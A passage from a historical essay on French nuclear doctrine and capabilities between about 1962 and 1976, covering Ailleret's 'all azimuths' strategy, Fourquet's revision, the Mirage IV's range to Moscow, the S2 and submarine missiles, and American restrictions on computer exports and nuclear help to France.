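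Soutou rejects that view. At the conference recorded by the CEA, he said that de Gaulle and the military chiefs were deeply and seriously committed to the doctrine, and that it was no mere *flatus vocis* (empty sound). It came with armament plans, which France did not pursue because of the crisis of 1968. He places the doctrine at the high point of what he calls French nuclear orthodoxy, a period of almost religious strictness between 1963 and 1969. France refused to join the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963 and declined to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

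Pelopidas and Philippe argue that France picked its weapons first and thought of reasons for them later, but their argument and Soutou's account mostly concern different weapons. France had chosen its bombers and first missiles well before Ailleret wrote, so the doctrine could only have shaped later weapons. Soutou did not say in his talk which weapons the plans covered or how far they had got. His word for them, "orientations", suggests something well short of a production order. His evidence shows that French leaders meant to have a force of this kind one day, but not that they had worked out how to use one against the United States.

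### Hughes's reading

Hughes, at the State Department, sent his assessment of Ailleret's views to the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, on 8 December 1967. *Unfit for purpose* reports the part about Ailleret's allowance for alliances in case deterrence did not save France from war. Hughes thought this might mean that the French force was credible only because the Soviet Union knew that the United States would have to take part in any conflict involving France.

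On this reading, the doctrine was much less independent than it sounded. France could insult the Americans and send their soldiers home, but it would still rely on them to deter Moscow. Pelopidas and Philippe take the memo as support for their view that France had a catalytic posture. It also fits Alphand's 1962 letter about triggering the American force.

Hughes put a good deal of weight on Ailleret's brief concession about joining an alliance later. Ailleret may have meant only that a country already at war takes whatever allies it can find, which implies nothing about why an enemy would fear French weapons. Hughes offered his interpretation only as a possibility, and those few lines cannot settle what de Gaulle expected the Americans to do. De Gaulle had left that question open in his own note of May 1963.

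If Hughes was right, though, France could apply its doctrine only to a limited extent. On his account, the French force deterred Moscow because the Americans would probably join in, so it depended on the Americans wanting to save France. Aiming part of that force at American cities would give them a reason to stay out, or to let the Soviet Union know that France was on its own.

### Fourquet's revision

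Ailleret died in an air crash on Réunion on 9 March 1968, six weeks after de Gaulle's speech. Michel Fourquet, an air force general, succeeded him. On 3 March 1969, Fourquet lectured at the Institut des hautes études de défense nationale, which teaches defence policy to officers and civilians. The *Revue de Défense nationale* published his text that May, seventeen months after it had published Ailleret's article.

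Fourquet had a more practical problem. France had an army and an air force near the central front in Germany, and a strategic force meant for Soviet cities. If Soviet troops made a limited attack, a French president would not want to choose at once between destroying Leningrad and doing nothing, and Soviet leaders would know it. French forces therefore needed a response between those two extremes.

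He therefore proposed that French ground and air forces first meet the invader with conventional weapons, to find out whether it was making a probe or a serious attack. If the invader kept advancing, France would use tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range arms for striking troops and bases, to warn that it would use its strategic force next. Fourquet expected the enemy to come from the east and French forces to fight in close coordination with the allies.

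This was very different from a force without a preferred enemy. It also somewhat resembled the flexible response that France had criticised NATO for adopting, since both put steps between the first shots and a strike on cities. But the French sequence was much shorter, because Fourquet wanted to test the enemy and warn it, not to fight a long battle in the hope of avoiding the strategic strike. France still rejects flexible response, as the defence analyst Corentin Brustlein pointed out in the CEA's conference volume.

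The later plans were clearly aimed east. Soutou says France had about 120 warheads for its "ultimate warning", some on aircraft and some on Pluton, a short-range missile that entered service in 1974. Their targets were the Soviet forces facing the French, along with bridges, bases and other essential points as far as East Germany and northern Czechoslovakia. French texts described the aim as destroying a whole section of the Soviet manoeuvre, which went beyond a warning. Soutou attributes this broader aim to the army, which wanted to influence the fighting as well as deter it.

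Some of the ideas in Fourquet's revision therefore began before Ailleret's article. A French defence council had launched the tactical nuclear programme in 1963, and planners started work on a doctrine for it the next year, but they finished only with the 1972 defence white paper. In December 1967, when Ailleret was asking for missiles that could reach the whole world, other parts of the French forces were preparing for a war in Germany.

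### Why France retreated

Of the possible causes of the retreat, Ailleret's death has the clearest date but is probably the weakest. *Un ultimo aspecto de la estrategia francesa* described him as the creator of the strike force, and the doctrine lost its best advocate when he died. But de Gaulle had adopted the doctrine in January, and he remained president for more than a year after the crash. He could have told Fourquet to keep it. At most, the change of chief gave the government a chance to revise the doctrine without making its author retract it.

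The unrest of May 1968 did more damage. It began with student protests and grew into a general strike of several million workers, which the government helped to end by accepting large pay rises, including a 35 per cent rise in the minimum wage. Soutou gives the crisis as the reason France did not pursue the armament plans. He does not explain the connection, but it was most likely money, since capital left the country and by November the franc was in serious trouble.

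De Gaulle cut public spending rather than devalue the franc, and the government called off the nuclear tests it had planned for 1969. The force was already expensive because France was building bombers, land-based missiles and submarines at the same time, though according to Pelopidas and Philippe, de Gaulle thought two of the three unnecessary. The Pierrelatte plant in the Rhône valley, which enriched uranium for the weapons, cost three times its original budget. Adding a fleet of intercontinental missiles would have been very hard to justify.

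Messmer, the minister responsible for the strike force, did not want an argument with the allies. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of its 1968–69 session, he told deputies that those in charge had to adapt the principles of defence to circumstances "with the means that they have or that they create". He added that his principles ought not to shock anyone in France or abroad.

The November crisis also exposed the weakness that Perrin had illustrated with Suez. To support the franc, France accepted a credit of 2 billion dollars from other leading financial powers, including the United States. Washington had used sterling to force concessions from Britain, but it did not use the loan in this way against de Gaulle. Still, less than a year after the all-azimuths article, France needed the financial goodwill of a country that the doctrine was meant to help it resist.

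On the night of 20 August 1968, the Soviet Union and four of its allies invaded Czechoslovakia to stop Alexander Dubček's reforms. Ailleret's argument depended on the Soviet threat having receded enough for France to consider others, but Soviet divisions were now moving into a country that bordered West Germany. De Gaulle condemned the invasion and blamed the division of Europe into two blocs, while his foreign minister, Michel Debré, treated it as an accident on the road to better relations with the East. Neither wanted to admit that it had discredited French policy. But the invasion made it much easier for officers planning France's defence to identify the preferred enemy.

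Relations with the United States were also improving. Johnson limited the bombing of North Vietnam in March 1968 and peace talks opened in Paris in May, which eased the fear that an American war in Asia would spread. His successor, Richard Nixon, admired de Gaulle and visited him in late February 1969. Fourquet gave his lecture the day after Nixon left. The timing was probably a coincidence, but a new article about defending France in every direction would have been diplomatically awkward that week.

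Of all these causes, money best explains why France did not build the weapons. It does not explain why Fourquet wrote about an enemy from the east, since a government can keep saying "all azimuths" without spending anything. The invasion of Czechoslovakia and the thaw with Washington better explain the change of language. The army's need for a usable plan explains the content of the new language, and would probably have forced some revision even if Ailleret had lived and the protests of May 1968 had not happened.

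De Gaulle resigned on 28 April 1969 after losing a referendum on regional and Senate reform. Fourquet had already given his lecture, so the resignation could not have caused the retreat from the all-azimuths doctrine, but it removed the one person with both the authority and the inclination to reverse him.

### A threat or a declaration of independence

A state that wants to threaten another needs a weapon that can reach it, and must convince the other that it might use that weapon in some fairly clear circumstances. France met neither condition with the United States. It had no missile that could cross the Atlantic, and Ailleret did not say what American action would provoke a French strike.

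De Gaulle could make a nuclear threat when he wanted to. Theatrum Belli's *La sanctuarisation du territoire national par l’atome* describes a 1963 reception where the Soviet ambassador, Sergei Vinogradov, warned him that any French strike would bring Soviet retaliation and that he would die in Paris. De Gaulle answered that they would die together, and walked off. The story may have been embellished, but it illustrates deterrence in which both men understood who was making the threat and who was its target. De Gaulle's recorded remarks to Gavin the year before were a complaint about American influence in Europe, not a nuclear threat.

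People who had no reason to flatter him also supported the political reading. In November 1961 General André Puget, Ailleret's predecessor, told the prime minister that the Mirage IV bombers had no deterrent value at the national level but would give the government a trump card to play with its allies. In 1965 Soviet analysts also described French nuclear weapons as a trump card in a political game against those allies. *Unfit for purpose* reports both remarks. Puget and the Soviets were judging the force France had, not the one Ailleret wanted, but they agreed that it served mainly to influence France's Western allies.

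Soutou's evidence does rule out the most dismissive version of this reading, that the doctrine was only a slogan. De Gaulle had spoken privately of "abusive protectors" as early as 1962, and he and his commanders apparently intended to build weapons that would have given the doctrine some substance. If they had succeeded, a French president in the 1980s could have threatened the United States in an emergency, whatever Ailleret had meant in 1967. American officials would have had to take account of such a force even if they thought its use very unlikely.

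The doctrine is best understood as a declaration of political independence, backed by a real but long-term plan to build the weapons it required. France's immediate use for it was to assert that it would decide for itself who its enemies were. Ailleret could therefore make an agreement with Lemnitzer in August and publish his article in December without contradicting himself. He was willing to fight beside the Americans, provided that France itself decided whether to do so when the time came.

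The policy of keeping French nuclear weapons under national control outlasted the missiles. Fourquet brought French planning closer to NATO's without giving the alliance any control over those weapons. France stayed in the alliance when the treaty's exit clause came into effect in 1969, but it did not return to the integrated command until 2009, and even then it kept its nuclear force outside that command.

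## 1964 to 1974: could French forces strike in every direction?

France's nuclear force first went on alert on 8 October 1964. It then consisted of one Mirage IV bomber with an atomic bomb and a tanker aircraft to refuel it, at Mont-de-Marsan in the south-west, according to FARAC, a French veterans' association. By 1968 there were 36 front-line Mirage IVs, but France had no strategic missiles in service until 1971, so the defence in all directions rested on a single type of aircraft when Ailleret and de Gaulle announced it.

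In *Unfit for purpose*, Pelopidas and Philippe compared French leaders' claims about these weapons with what the weapons could do. They concluded that the force was neither independent nor a credible deterrent until 1974 at the earliest.

### A bomber for a joint attack

The air force had planned for the Mirage IV to join the Americans and the British in destroying 20 Soviet cities, among them Moscow, Leningrad and Kiev. In a classified note of 21 April 1959, its chief of staff estimated that France would need about 40 bombers to take responsibility for two of them. To attack alone, it would need at least 316 to overcome the Soviet air defences, which he did not consider credible.

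A military programme law that November set the first generation of the force at 40 bombs, with aircraft to deliver them. France therefore bought about as many bombers as its air force thought sufficient for a tenth of an allied attack, while de Gaulle presented them as a national deterrent. The 36 front-line aircraft were about a ninth of the number the 1959 note required for a French attack without allies.

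They were also smaller than the aircraft the chief of staff had in mind. In the spring of 1959 Dassault was working on the Mirage IVB, which was twice the size of the prototype and needed either four engines or two large American ones. The armed forces minister, Pierre Guillaumat, cancelled it in August because of its cost and engineering risks, and France settled for the Mirage IVA. Gallois later said that de Gaulle could not accept American engines. If so, he was less strict about other parts, since the IVA flew with American radios and a British navigation radar.

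Planners soon realised that the IVA would have to refuel in flight on the way to its Soviet targets and could not come back. In January 1961 General Grimal, the air force's second-in-command, told the French attachés in London and Washington to look for "second choice" tankers. He would accept poor ones because France would refuel the bombers only when it had to use "the weapon of despair". Messmer asked the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, for tankers in July 1962, and the United States sold France 12 Boeing KC-135s.

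### The distance to Moscow

Pelopidas and Philippe tested whether the tankers solved the problem. A bomber from Cambrai, in northern France, could not fly straight across Eastern Europe because of the air defences there. The northern route, past the tip of Denmark and over Finland, was about 1,650 miles long. Refuelling added only about 300 miles, because the tanker had to top up the bomber early in the flight. From there the sum is short:

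1,650 − 300 = 1,350 miles still to fly

15,000 litres ÷ 17.5 litres per mile ≈ 860 miles of fuel

The bomber would have run dry almost 500 miles short of Moscow.

The result depends heavily on fuel consumption, which Pelopidas and Philippe estimated partly from a prototype's speed-record flights. Their figure of 17.5 litres a mile assumes that the aircraft flew half the distance faster than sound. For a flight entirely below the speed of sound, they estimated 12 litres a mile, which gives a range of 1,250 miles, only 100 miles short. The bomber would have arrived if it had used 11.1 litres a mile. An air force map of May 1961 did show Moscow within reach by the northern route, on a one-way mission.

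Published figures do not settle the matter, because it is not always clear what they measure. In June 1964 Air & Space Forces Magazine gave the official figure of 1,000 miles as a radius, the distance an aircraft can fly out and still return. Time's *The Razor's Edge* gave the same figure as the whole range. If it was a radius, a crew that did not intend to return could fly about twice as far, enough to reach Moscow without a tanker.

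Soviet air defences make this uncertainty less important. Flying slowly at high altitude saved the most fuel but also made the bomber easiest to shoot down. In 1965, a year after the bomber entered service, the air force made low-level attack its main mission because Soviet anti-aircraft missiles had improved. Flying low halved the range, so even if the bomber could fly 2,000 miles at high altitude, it could fly only about 1,000 near the ground. With the 300 miles added by refuelling, it would still fall well short of Moscow if it flew low all the way. The bomber also never received a terrain-following radar, and this limited how low its crews could safely fly.

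French forces could probably reach a few of the 20 cities that were closer than Moscow. One was Kaliningrad, on the Baltic coast, about 800 miles from Cambrai in a straight line. But Soviet leaders valued these cities much less than the capital, so the threat to destroy them was weaker.

The damage would also have fallen far short of de Gaulle's targets. Pelopidas and Philippe estimate that a 50-kiloton bomb would have killed between 40,000 and 130,000 people in a large Soviet city. If all 36 bombers had got through and each had killed 130,000, the total would have been about 4.7 million, less than a sixth of his lowest target of 30 million. Only nine aircraft were ready to take off at any given time, and another nine could follow within two hours.

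The tankers could also fail. During a drill at the Orange base, a faulty display panel apparently led one crew to believe their mission was real. They took off with an atomic bomb and, as their orders required, ignored repeated attempts to recall them. They turned back only because no tanker was waiting at the refuelling point, and de Gaulle's staff never told him about the incident.

### Land-based missiles that faced east

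The S2, France's first strategic missile, was based in silos on the Albion plateau in Provence. According to *Un demi-siècle d'aéronautique en France* (Arnaud, Beau and colleagues, 2004), a history of the programme by French armaments engineers, the two-stage, solid-fuel missile carried a 150-kiloton warhead more than 3,000 km. Six of the eight test flights of a guided prototype failed in 1967 and 1968, the years of the all-azimuths doctrine. The first nine missiles entered service in August 1971, three years late, and another nine followed in April 1972.

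These missiles could not fire in every direction. An inertial guidance unit tracks a missile's position by measuring its movements with gyroscopes and accelerometers, so it has to start with an exact bearing. A one-degree error at launch would put an S2 about 50 km off target at full range. French engineers could not align the unit accurately on every bearing, so the missile could be aimed only within 60 degrees either side of a fixed direction.

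That covered a third of the compass. If the fixed direction pointed at Moscow, north-east of the plateau, the arc ran from slightly west of north to slightly south of east, and New York was about 50 degrees outside it. The missiles could not have reached the United States anyway, since their range was 3,000 km and Boston is about 6,000 km from the plateau. The planners had chosen that range because it was enough to reach most of their intended targets, which were in the Soviet Union.

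The companies that built the guidance unit, SAGEM and SFENA, relied on American patents and on know-how from American engineers. Arnaud and colleagues describe how SAGEM got its share. France's own laboratory had produced disappointing results. The United States would help its allies with short-range battlefield missiles but not with strategic ones, so French officials used a battlefield missile programme to obtain licences, and SAGEM signed an agreement with the American firm Kearfott. The officials knew that the State Department would eventually object that the same knowledge could guide a strategic missile. It objected after about a year, but by then SAGEM had learned enough that the French could lose interest in the battlefield missile.

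Pelopidas and Philippe find it ironically logical that a missile with American-derived guidance could fire only at the Soviet Union. But they attribute the restriction to a technical cause, and nothing in their account suggests that Washington asked for it. Still, France built part of its hedge with technology licensed to it as an ally. It probably would not have got the licences if it had openly threatened the United States in 1960.

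### Submarines and the Atlantic

France's first missile submarine, *Le Redoutable*, went on patrol in January 1972 with 16 M1 missiles. Each could carry a 500-kiloton warhead a little over 2,500 km. Arnaud and colleagues say this short range confined the submarines to the North Sea or the Norwegian Sea, where the risk of detection was very high. The M2, which entered service in 1974, had a range of more than 3,000 km and gave the submarines more room to hide.

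A submarine can carry a short-range missile towards a distant target, so these were the first French weapons that could have hit an American city without repeated refuelling. Boston is about 5,100 km from the submarine base near Brest. *Le Redoutable* would have had it in range after sailing 2,600 km west, which takes roughly a week at 10 knots.

| Weapon | In service | Approximate range | What an attack on Boston would have required |
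|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage IV | 1964 | 1,900 km one way with one refuelling, on the figures of Pelopidas and Philippe | Several refuellings over 5,100 km of ocean |
| S2 | 1971 | Over 3,000 km | Impossible: about 6,000 km away and outside the firing arc |
| M1 | 1972 | Over 2,500 km | A submarine about 2,600 km west of Brest |
| M2 | 1974 | Over 3,000 km | A submarine about 2,100 km west of Brest |

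A Mirage strike on North America was very unlikely. Tankers could have accompanied the bombers further over the open Atlantic than on the way to Moscow, but the tankers were American-built, and the bombers would have had to get past North American air defences.

A submarine attack was more feasible, but France would have lost its deterrent against the Soviet Union while the submarine was in position. A submarine close enough to hit Boston with an M1 would have been about 5,000 km from Moscow, twice the missile's range, and in 1972 France could not count on having a second submarine at sea to cover the east. The first would also have had to hide from the US Navy, which had laid listening devices on the Atlantic seabed to track Soviet submarines. From 1972 France could in principle have struck an American city, but it could not have threatened both superpowers at once, as the doctrine implied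 it could.

### The missile France did not build

Ailleret wanted a force based on French soil that could deter any country, and only an intercontinental missile could have provided it. Evidence about this missile is limited because Soutou did not describe the weapons in the armament plans that France dropped after the crisis of 1968.

The warhead was one obstacle. A paper by Couve de Murville, de Gaulle's foreign minister for most of his presidency, had warned that so small a missile force would need warheads of about a megaton to be effective. It questioned whether France could have them in ten years and gave only a vague idea of the cost. The hydrogen bomb that France tested on 24 August 1968 was still about the size of a saloon car. Three days later, a reporter asked Messmer how long it would take to produce a thermonuclear warhead and a missile to carry it. *France Plans Early Nuclear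 Arms* (1968), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported his answer that ten years would be a very pessimistic estimate. Asked where France would aim such weapons, he said only that strategic nuclear arms were meant for cities in every country that had them.

Messmer was counting on the government for the money, and a decision was due at the end of the year. By then American intelligence analysts thought that economic trouble, partly caused by the unrest in May, was slowing the whole nuclear programme, according to the summary of *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 22-68, 'French Nuclear Weapons and Delivery Capabilities'* (1968), held by the Wilson Center. Military spending fell from 4.34 per cent of national product in 1968 to 3.58 per cent in 1969, the largest drop in figures going back to 1964, according to a report of the Sénat, the upper house of parliament.

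The missiles France ordered are better evidence of its priorities. In 1967, the year of Ailleret's article, the government decided to develop the M2, which added 500 km to the range of the submarine missile. In 1972 it ordered a replacement for the S2 with a range of about 3,500 km. That was still far too short to reach the United States, so by then France had given up on worldwide range for its land-based force. Ailleret's megaton warheads arrived at the end of 1976 on the M20 submarine missile, which had no more range than the M2.

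### Surviving a first strike

Even a force aimed only at the Soviet Union needed a second-strike capability. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee examined the French force in 1969 and 1972, in reports that Pelopidas and Philippe use. In 1972 the committee called France's lack of any system to warn of a missile attack "a serious weakness". Without one, a French president might learn of an attack only when the first warheads exploded.

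The committee saw a high probability that a surprise attack would destroy all 18 silos. It thought the Mirage IVs also had very poor prospects of surviving, even if France had enough political warning to spread them among more airfields. It concluded that France lacked a credible second-strike force. French weapons might be useful for striking first, but the committee found it "virtually impossible to visualise circumstances" in which France would do so.

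Arnaud and colleagues record that engineers had considered mobile missiles instead of silos, on roads, railways and waterways in France and even on roads in the Sahara. Fixed silos were easier to build, and the Americans had chosen them for their own Minuteman missiles. But the Soviet Union would have had to hit about a thousand silos to destroy the Minutemen, and only 18 to destroy the French missiles.

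Submarines were the best answer to this weakness. France had three in service by the end of 1974, so Pelopidas and Philippe treat that year as the earliest date for a credible deterrent, though they are not certain that France had one even then. A navy needs two submarines available at all times to guarantee that one is always on patrol, and an official told an oral-history project that France had an average of 1.9 available between July 1974 and August 1976. According to a French naval view from 1975, published by the U.S. Naval Institute, a submarine would be very hard to destroy in its patrol area but much more exposed on the way there, especially near its base. Mines or another submarine might sink it, and France might never know which country was responsible.

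### What Washington and Moscow thought

American officials had been sceptical of the Mirage IV since before it entered service. The CIA's *The French Nuclear Strike Force Program* (1963) called its radius inadequate and judged that the whole weapon system fell short of French requirements. Joseph Alsop called the force "a military lemon of the first order" and estimated that only one aircraft would reach its target.

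In the same report of 31 May 1963, the CIA inferred from an article by Messmer that France would probably not deploy land-based missiles, although it allowed that the French might change their minds. The French defence council had approved between 20 and 30 of them four weeks earlier. The agency's doubts about the bomber's range were better founded, because French officers and engineers shared them.

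The Soviet evidence is weaker. Pelopidas and Philippe found no sign that the Mirage IV influenced the Soviet Union's development of interceptors. They also quote a report that the Soviet embassy in Paris wrote in March 1964, seven months before the first bomber went on alert. Soviet diplomats expected the French force to add little to Western strength for some years, but they attributed this opinion to Americans and French politicians, so they may only have been repeating what they had read in Western newspapers.

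In October 1970 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, took President Georges Pompidou to the command centre of the Soviet missile forces and invited him to turn a launch key. "You have just destroyed France," he told him. Pompidou did not enjoy the joke. The exchange showed how easily the Soviet Union could destroy France, but it doesn't tell us whether Brezhnev feared French bombs, because he had no reason to reveal that to a French president. Historians would need records of Soviet leaders' private discussions to find out, and Pelopidas and Philippe do not cite any.

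### The case for the French force

Gallois's supporters could accept many of these criticisms and still think the force deterred the Soviet Union, because Gallois held that residual doubt was enough. To have an 80 per cent chance of destroying all 18 silos, Soviet planners needed nearly a 99 per cent chance against each one, assuming independent results. If they had only a 90 per cent chance against each, there was about an 85 per cent chance that at least one missile would survive. The British committee believed that the Soviets could do better than this, but a cautious Soviet general might have hesitated to promise it.

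A surviving S2 could have destroyed the centre of a city. Whether that would have deterred Moscow depends on how much it wanted to defeat France and how likely it thought a French president was to fire, and engineers cannot measure either. Gallois argued that the Soviet Union would have negotiated with Hungary in 1956 instead of invading if the Hungarians had been able to inflict three Hiroshimas. Air & Space Forces Magazine found this reasonable in 1964, given how strongly the United States had reacted to a few dozen Soviet missiles in Cuba. Cuba supports Gallois only in part. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, but the Soviet Union still had to remove its own missiles. It might also have destroyed the Hungarian weapons before anyone could use them, a danger the French force also faced before it had submarines.

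The article made a better point about the bomber's range. If France had reached the point of bombing Soviet cities, its aircraft would probably have had no base to return to, so the one-way mission was less of a weakness than critics thought.

In 1962, as Kennedy's adviser, McGeorge Bundy called the French nuclear force a danger to everyone, including the French. But in 1988 he wrote that by the time de Gaulle left office in 1969, French nuclear forces "were comparable to those of the United Kingdom", and he called the achievement remarkable. The comparison was generous, because Britain's Polaris submarines took over its deterrent in mid-1969, while France had no missile submarine on patrol until 1972. Still, Bundy had reason to admire how much the French had built themselves, since Britain had bought its missiles from the United States.

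Several historians also rate the force higher than Pelopidas and Philippe do. Jean Doise and Maurice Vaïsse consider the deterrent a reality in 1969, although it had only just become operational. Christian Malis, who wrote a book about Gallois, says that the Mirage IV could reach most of its targets and return. His claim is hard to reconcile with Grimal's instructions of 1961 or with the air force's map, which showed Moscow as a one-way trip. In the proceedings of the 2024 conference, published by the CEA, the historian Dominique Mongin attributes the success of the French programme to the continuity of its doctrine and organisation. His argument supports the force of the 1980s better than the bombers of 1964. The CEA also makes the warheads, so it has an interest in a favourable history.

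Other historians credit the force with giving France the confidence to challenge the superpowers. Pelopidas and Philippe reject this, arguing that neither allies nor enemies thought the weapons credible. De Gaulle expelled the American bases in 1966, when France had a few dozen bombers of doubtful range and no missiles. He evidently did not need a credible second-strike capability to defy Washington, though owning a bomb may have helped him persuade the French that the risk was acceptable.

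## 1962 to 1985: what Washington withheld and what it gave

In a June 1962 speech, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that small national nuclear forces like France's were dangerous, expensive and unconvincing as deterrents. Yet that same year the United States agreed to sell France tanker aircraft to refuel its Mirage IV nuclear bombers.

On 1 August 1963 Kennedy made all further American assistance depend on France bringing its nuclear policy into line with the McMahon Act and integrating it into NATO, as the computer historian Mounier-Kuhn records in *Les supercalculateurs* (2013). That January, de Gaulle had refused to put his nuclear force into a NATO fleet, so he was unlikely to accept.

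### The directive of April 1964

President Johnson made this position a standing order in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294*, which Bundy signed on 20 April 1964. The administration opposed nuclear forces in additional countries unless they were part of a NATO force. Their targets would be set in NATO plans, and a country could use its weapons for its own purposes only when its supreme national interests were at stake. Britain had accepted such terms in 1962, and France could probably have had far more American help by doing the same.

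The order told officials to stop anything likely to significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of French warheads and strategic delivery systems. It also told them to stop anything that would identify the United States as a major supplier or collaborator, so they could refuse to sell even an item of little technical value if the sale would give that impression. Both rules applied to private companies and to sales through third parties. But the order was not meant to unduly restrict cooperation on non-strategic programmes.

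That exception was hard to apply because an engine or a computer can serve either kind of programme. A note from about May 1964, published by the declassification website The Black Vault (1964), records a decision to keep selling France a Pratt & Whitney jet engine even though this would improve French nuclear capability.

Later that year the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission asked for a ruling on two more cases. Rusk, in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*, wanted to deliver 63 kilograms of uranium-235 that France had requested under a 1959 agreement. A refusal would have caused the French only minor technical inconvenience, and they would have seen it as a broken promise. The other case concerned two computers, which no agreement between the governments covered. Rusk wanted more time to decide whether blocking them would slow the French programme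 enough to justify interfering with trade.

### Eleven years without an American computer for the weapons designers

Weapons designers use computers to calculate how a bomb's materials heat up, move and react in the instant before it flies apart. This lets them reject many designs without testing them. In 1964, Control Data announced its 6600, then the fastest computer in the world, and IBM announced a competitor. The French atomic energy commission, the CEA, took an interest in these machines.

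Mounier-Kuhn dates the refusal of an export licence to May 1965. Other French accounts date it to May 1966, two months after de Gaulle announced that France was leaving the integrated command. The two dates may refer to different stages of the same dispute.

In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the American treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, reached a compromise. The CEA's civil side could buy large American computers, but its military applications division, which designed the warheads, could not. The civil side received a Control Data 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968. Because the same machine could run both civil and weapons calculations, the arrangement relied on French assurances about its use. Nixon relaxed this requirement in April 1971. After that, France had to give special assurances only for computers that could move more than 200 million bits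 per second, according to *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (Kissinger, 1971).

The weapons designers were still waiting in 1975. Their attempt to buy a Control Data 7600, the successor to the 6600, had run into trouble that had little to do with nuclear strategy. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, two of Kissinger's advisers, explained that Kissinger had promised the French in 1974 to consider a request sympathetically. The Pentagon had indicated that it saw no problem, so the French ordered the machine through a French affiliate of Control Data. American officials had repeatedly told IBM that it could not sell advanced computers for French weapons work, so when IBM learned of the order, its vice-chairman complained to the State Department.

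Lodal and Sonnenfeldt recommended approving one large computer and letting the French choose the maker. Kissinger rejected that in September 1975. By May 1976 he had changed his mind, and in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* he asked for an exception to the 1964 directive. According to the State Department's record of their conversation, President Gerald Ford told French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing that month that he had decided but still had to sort out a problem with IBM.

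The civil side waited 29 months for its first machine, by Mounier-Kuhn's dates, while the weapons designers waited eleven years for an American president to decide in their favour.

The delay's effect on the French is harder to judge. They had computers, including a Stretch, IBM's most powerful machine of the early 1960s, which the CEA had bought. Kissinger thought in 1976 that if Washington refused again, the French would combine several less advanced American computers they already owned, which would slow their work somewhat but not stop it.

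France also tested its hydrogen bomb in August 1968, while the ban on the weapons division was in force. The French designers may have needed the right idea more than computing speed. Soutou (2011), in *La France et la non-prolifération nucléaire*, describes how Sir William Cook, one of the creators of the British hydrogen bomb, gave them a short technical hint in 1967. They had already thought of the approach Cook suggested but considered it unpromising. Soutou regards the episode as established, although he does not know why Cook did it or whether Washington was behind it. A faster computer might have led the French to reconsider the approach sooner, but Cook's hint largely served the same purpose.

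### Did the refusal cause the Plan Calcul?

In July 1966 the French government launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a national computer industry. The plan set up a government office for computing and a new company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII). Popular accounts often present the plan as de Gaulle's answer to the American refusal.

The order of events fits this account, and the refusal certainly angered French officials. But the American company General Electric had given them another reason to worry in 1964, when it took control of Bull, France's leading computer maker. By the end of 1965 the government had several reports on the state of the industry, and it would have had to decide what to do about the industry even if Washington had granted the licence.

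The products are better evidence of the plan's purpose, because a government that mainly wanted to replace the 6600 would have built a very large scientific computer. According to Mounier-Kuhn, the plan aimed at mid-range business computers, and its large computer, the P4, remained very vague. The most powerful model he describes in any detail, the Iris 80, was roughly level with a mid-range IBM. The historical evidence therefore indicates that the refusal was a trigger and a useful political argument for the plan, but not that it was the sole cause. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study of the programme's archives, places the programme within de Gaulle's wider Cold War foreign policy.

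The plan did poorly as a substitute for American technology. CII was formed by merging two French firms, one of which had worked on the nuclear force using technology bought from the American company TRW. The French heritage programme PATSTEC records that CII's 10070 computer was also of American origin. The government had hoped to start an ordinary commercial industry, but *Plan Calcul* shows that the government ended up as the programme's funder, entrepreneur and customer. In 1975 it gave up on an independent CII and arranged a merger with the partly American-owned Honeywell-Bull.

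French customers had meanwhile bought large computers from any supplier they could. By 1969 France had 148 of them, of all makes, more than any other country in Europe. Control Data's French subsidiary had 32 computers in the country, including seven from the 6000 series. The embargo applied to one use of these machines, and while it lasted the rest of the country became more dependent on foreign suppliers.

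### The bases and what survived them

Washington reacted much more calmly to losing its bases in France than to the French bomb. After de Gaulle's re-election in December 1965, Rusk sent his ambassadors a commentary by Douglas Dillon, acting secretary of state in 1959 and later Treasury secretary. The State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to All NATO Missions* advised them to make no substantial concessions to de Gaulle, but to be very polite and avoid reprisals "no matter what the temptation". If he asked the troops to leave, the United States should agree gracefully and move its supply lines. Dillon also advised keeping France's place in NATO visibly open. He opposed any bilateral agreement to replace it, because this would make it harder for a later French government to return.

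Dillon opposed reprisals partly out of kindness and partly out of calculation. He believed they would rally French opinion behind de Gaulle, and he expected a friendlier successor. His policy explains how France could expel American forces in 1966 and still be buying American computers a year later.

The Americans had to leave France by 1 April 1967. NATO's military headquarters moved from the edge of Paris to Casteau in Belgium, and its political headquarters to Brussels. Washington claimed compensation for what it had to leave behind, and the claim took years to settle. In late 1974 France offered $100 million and President Ford accepted, according to the State Department's volume of diplomatic documents, *France, 1973–1976*.

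French army units in Germany had American Honest John rockets, whose nuclear warheads stayed in American custody. The United States withdrew the warheads in 1966, and the army had no nuclear missile of its own until Pluton entered service in 1974. France also lost its place in the bodies where the allies planned for nuclear war, including the Nuclear Planning Group, which NATO was then setting up.

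The Ailleret–Lemnitzer agreement of August 1967 restored some military cooperation. It let staffs plan for French troops in Germany to join a NATO counter-attack, but the troops would take part only if the French government decided to fight, and they would stay under French command. Lemnitzer signed as NATO's supreme commander, so the agreement was consistent with Dillon's advice against a separate arrangement between Washington and Paris. In 1974 the two sides extended the planning to more of the French army.

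France also kept its air-defence radars linked to NATO's warning network. The radars could detect bombers approaching over West Germany, though not ballistic missiles, and even a few extra minutes of warning might have let some of the Mirage IVs take off. So the force that was supposed to give France its independence relied partly on the alliance to survive an air attack. The allies benefited too, since they could still fly across French territory, which separated NATO's northern members from its southern ones.

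### Nixon's reversal

Nixon did not share his predecessors' dislike of the French force. American help began in 1970, after he and Pompidou had improved relations. Soutou says it started with preventing accidents. American officials were worried about the technical safety of the first French weapons.

Washington kept the early exchanges narrow. In November 1971 John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, wrote to his French counterpart, Jean Blancard, about the safety procedures and systems that their experts could discuss. Rogers passed on the letter in *Cable from William P. Rogers to American Embassy Paris* (1971). The letter excluded Restricted Data, the American legal category that covers the design of nuclear weapons.

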